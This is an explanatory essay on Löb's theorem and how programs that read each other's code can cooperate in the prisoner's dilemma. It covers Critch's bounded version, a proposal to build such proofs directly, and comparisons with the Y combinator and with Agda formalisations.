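| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting pays 1 more. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of 2.

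Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, but adding a comment to one copy makes both defect.

Proofs allow something less fragile. Let A and B be programs that work like DupocBot in the previous section, each looking for a proof in PA that the other will cooperate, but with no limit on the search. Their code can otherwise be quite different. Each program seems to need the other to go first, so one would expect both searches to fail. But PA can reason from their code as follows:

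1. Suppose "A and B both cooperate" has a proof. Then "B cooperates" has a proof, so A finds one and cooperates.
2. "A cooperates" has a proof too, so B finds one and cooperates.
3. So if "A and B both cooperate" has a proof, A and B both cooperate.

Step 3 has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both programs cooperate, so each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates. If PA is sound, it cannot prove that a defector will cooperate, so neither program can be exploited.

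In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs do. All of them got it wrong at first, as Critch had. Some expected an endless regress, and others predicted cooperation for a bad reason, such as that it would be better for both. This informal evidence suggests that programs make the question much easier to understand but don't make the answer any more obvious.

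### Searches that end

Without a limit on the search, a program that finds no proof would search forever and never defect. The 2010 post *AI cooperation in practice* therefore limits the search in its puzzle. A program checks all proofs up to some enormous size, returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 0. The puzzle is to work out what the program returns.

The ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't settle this, because the proof it guarantees might be too long. Critch's bounded version settles it if the limit is large enough. It guarantees a proof of a statement p(k) for every large enough k, provided that the system proves "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)" and f(k) grows fast enough. Critch expects that, for a well-designed proof system, f(k) only needs to grow faster than the number of digits in k.

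The proof follows the standard one and keeps a budget of characters for every box:

- Combining a proof of A → B with a proof of A adds a fixed number of characters.
- Applying a general result to a particular k costs roughly as many characters as k has digits.
- Proving that a proof exists takes more characters than the proof itself, by an amount that depends on the system.

When k is large, the characters needed for all these steps total less than f(k). For two programs that search proofs of up to k characters, f(k) is k. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, writing it in binary takes only 333 digits, which leaves plenty of room for the argument in a proof of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters. Critch also shows that programs with different limits and different code cooperate, provided that both limits are large enough and each program allows extra length for opponents with longer code.

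The result can still feel like a trick, because it seems that B could defect at the last second and get the payoff of 3. B can't do this against A, even if the programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. If B's code led it to defect, there would be no proof that B cooperates, and A would defect too.

### Building the proof directly

Nobody could run these programs with such limits, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. In *Direct construction of proofs in polynomial time* (December 2026), cousin_it proposed that the programs write the proof instead of searching for it. A free version of the AI model Sonnet suggested the main idea.

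For two identical programs, the task comes down to writing one program, Program, that returns a proof of the sentence P: "Program returns a valid proof of P". The obvious worry is that the proof has to describe every step that went into producing it, including the steps that wrote the description, and so would have to be longer than itself. The proposal divides the work between two subprograms:

- **Helper** returns a proof of a conditional sentence, H: if Helper's output validly proves H, then Program's output validly proves P.
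- **VerifyHelper** runs Helper, records every step and checks the result. It then turns this record into a proof that Helper returned a valid proof of H.

Program combines the two proofs by modus ponens to get P. The record of Helper's run makes up most of the final proof. Helper doesn't need to reproduce that record, so no proof has to contain itself. Helper can instead use a short general proof that VerifyHelper's recorder and proof checker work on every input.

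This would replace exponential time with polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. cousin_it didn't code the method. The method is also sensitive to small changes in an opponent's code, which a search could tolerate. Programs might help others, though, by publishing partial proofs about themselves.

The proposal removes a practical difficulty, but it isn't much easier to believe. The sentence H has almost the same form as L, and cousin_it admits that the proposal, like Löb's theorem, feels like getting something for nothing.

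### A proof that refers to itself

Critch wants the theorem to be easier to grasp because it shows how agents can cooperate without simulating each other in their heads. The proof he asks for in *Open technical problem*, which refers to itself as a whole instead of using L, would go roughly like this:

1. This document is a proof of φ.
2. So φ has a proof.
3. By the hypothesis □φ → φ, φ is true.

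This is much shorter than the standard proof, and its self-reference is like that of a contract or a set of bylaws. Critch guessed that working out the details would take him about three months. He knew that one can construct such a proof using Löb's theorem, but that wouldn't help someone trying to understand the theorem. The hard part is constructing it without going through the usual proof first.

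Nate Soares objected in the discussion that all the difficulty of the proof is in justifying line 1. Checking the document line by line can't justify it, because the check would need at least one step for every line, including its own, and the proof would never end. The document therefore has to refer to itself indirectly, and Soares argued that setting up this indirect reference is the usual proof of Löb's theorem.

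### Recursion with quotation marks

Soares based this on a comparison with the Y combinator, a device from programming theory for recursion. Krishnaswami (2016) had already published the same comparison in *lobs theorem is almost y combinator*.

The factorial function multiplies a whole number by all the smaller positive ones, so the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Programmers usually define it recursively: the factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of a larger number n is n times the factorial of n − 1. This definition uses the function's own name, but the Y combinator makes it possible to define the same function without naming it.

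Let f be an operation that takes any function s and returns a new function, which gives 1 for 0 and n × s(n − 1) for larger n. The factorial function is the function x for which x = f(x). To construct it, define

g(s) = f(s(s))

and let x be g(g). Putting g in place of s gives g(g) = f(g(g)), so x = f(x). Applying g to itself does the work of a name.

To compare this with Löb's theorem, we treat proofs as programs. A proof of A → B is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of □φ → φ is then a program f that takes the *text* of a proof of φ and returns a proof of φ. Löb's theorem gives us a program x that satisfies

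x = f("x")

Here x is a proof of φ that we get by running f on x's own text. The construction is the same as before, except that we apply each program to a quoted copy of itself instead of to itself directly. Krishnaswami points out that if we erase the quotation, the proof of Löb's theorem becomes exactly the Y combinator.

For s(s) to make sense, s has to be a program that accepts programs of its own kind. With quotation added, s must be a proof of a statement S that is equivalent to □S → φ, which is the equivalence that defines the sentence L. This makes L seem less arbitrary, because it describes the kind of program that can be run on its own text.

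Soares therefore challenged Critch to find a simpler device than the Y combinator, without the complication of quotation. The obvious candidates don't help. Writing f(f(f(…))) forever gives an infinite program, and putting one more f in front of the Y combinator's output doesn't simplify it. Critch accepted that a self-referring proof would need much of the same machinery and would probably be longer than the usual one. He still thought it would help people, such as lawyers, who are used to documents that refer to themselves.

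Critch's search does not seem to have succeeded. Soares's argument doesn't rule out success, but it makes it unlikely that a three-line proof would stay short once someone filled in line 1. Krishnaswami concludes that Löb's theorem is no more mysterious than recursion. This helps people who are comfortable with the Y combinator, but most people, including many programmers, aren't.

### Three versions in Agda

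A reader suggested to Critch that Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein had already found the proof he wanted. In *Löb's Theorem*, they use Agda, a proof assistant that treats proofs as programs, to develop three versions of the theorem, each assuming less than the one before.

**The theorem as a rule.** This 12-line version defines a tiny language with Löb's theorem built in as a rule, Löb(f). Running Löb(f) means running f on the text of Löb(f), which is the equation x = f("x") again. This version shows that adding the rule to a suitable language causes no contradiction, but it doesn't derive the rule from anything simpler.

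One version of the proof, about a hundred lines long, assumes that the language can form statements that refer to their own text, much as a Python program can open and read its own file. It then constructs the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then X" and derives the theorem in the usual way.

**A way to add quotation marks.** This version assumes only a function that turns any text into a quoted copy, like `repr` in the self-printing Python program. The template for the sentence has a hole, which has to be filled with a template that has a hole, and so on. Agda requires an exact type for everything, and this template's type would be infinitely long, so the three authors hide the type of whatever fills the hole and check it later.

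The reader's proof still relied on the assumed quotation function. Critch replied that it also wasn't what he was looking for, because it uses the sentence L.

Their programming view is a helpful way to think about the theorem. A program of type □X → X takes the text of any program of type X and runs it, so it is an interpreter. If a language had its own interpreter for every type, one could write the program "run the text of this program", which never finishes. So a language in which every program is guaranteed to finish can't contain a complete interpreter for itself. The logical counterpart is that PA can't prove its own soundness schema.

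### Löb's Lemma

Critch's more modest simplification, in *Löb’s Lemma*, keeps L but changes the order of the explanation. He separates the part of the standard proof that doesn't use the hypothesis □φ → φ and turns it into a result of its own:

If PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ), then PA ⊢ □L ↔ □φ.

In words, L is provable exactly when φ is. The direction from □L to □φ is line 9 of the standard derivation. For the other direction, φ implies "if L is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to L, so any proof of φ gives a proof of L.

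Critch finds this intuitive because L means "if this sentence is provable, then φ" and has hardly any content apart from φ. But the lemma establishes only that L is *provable* if and only if φ is. If φ is 0 = 1, then L is Gödel's sentence G, which is true if PA is consistent, even though φ is false.

Given the lemma, the proof of Löb's theorem takes six short lines, which match the standard derivation from line 9 to the end. This helps with one common difficulty by showing exactly where the proof uses the hypothesis. The proof still relies on the derivability conditions and the construction of L, but these are now mostly inside the lemma.

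One commenter on the post thought this division hides the most important part, the equation x = f("x"), and offered a one-line proof based on Krishnaswami's. But someone who doesn't already think of proofs as programs will probably find the lemma easier.
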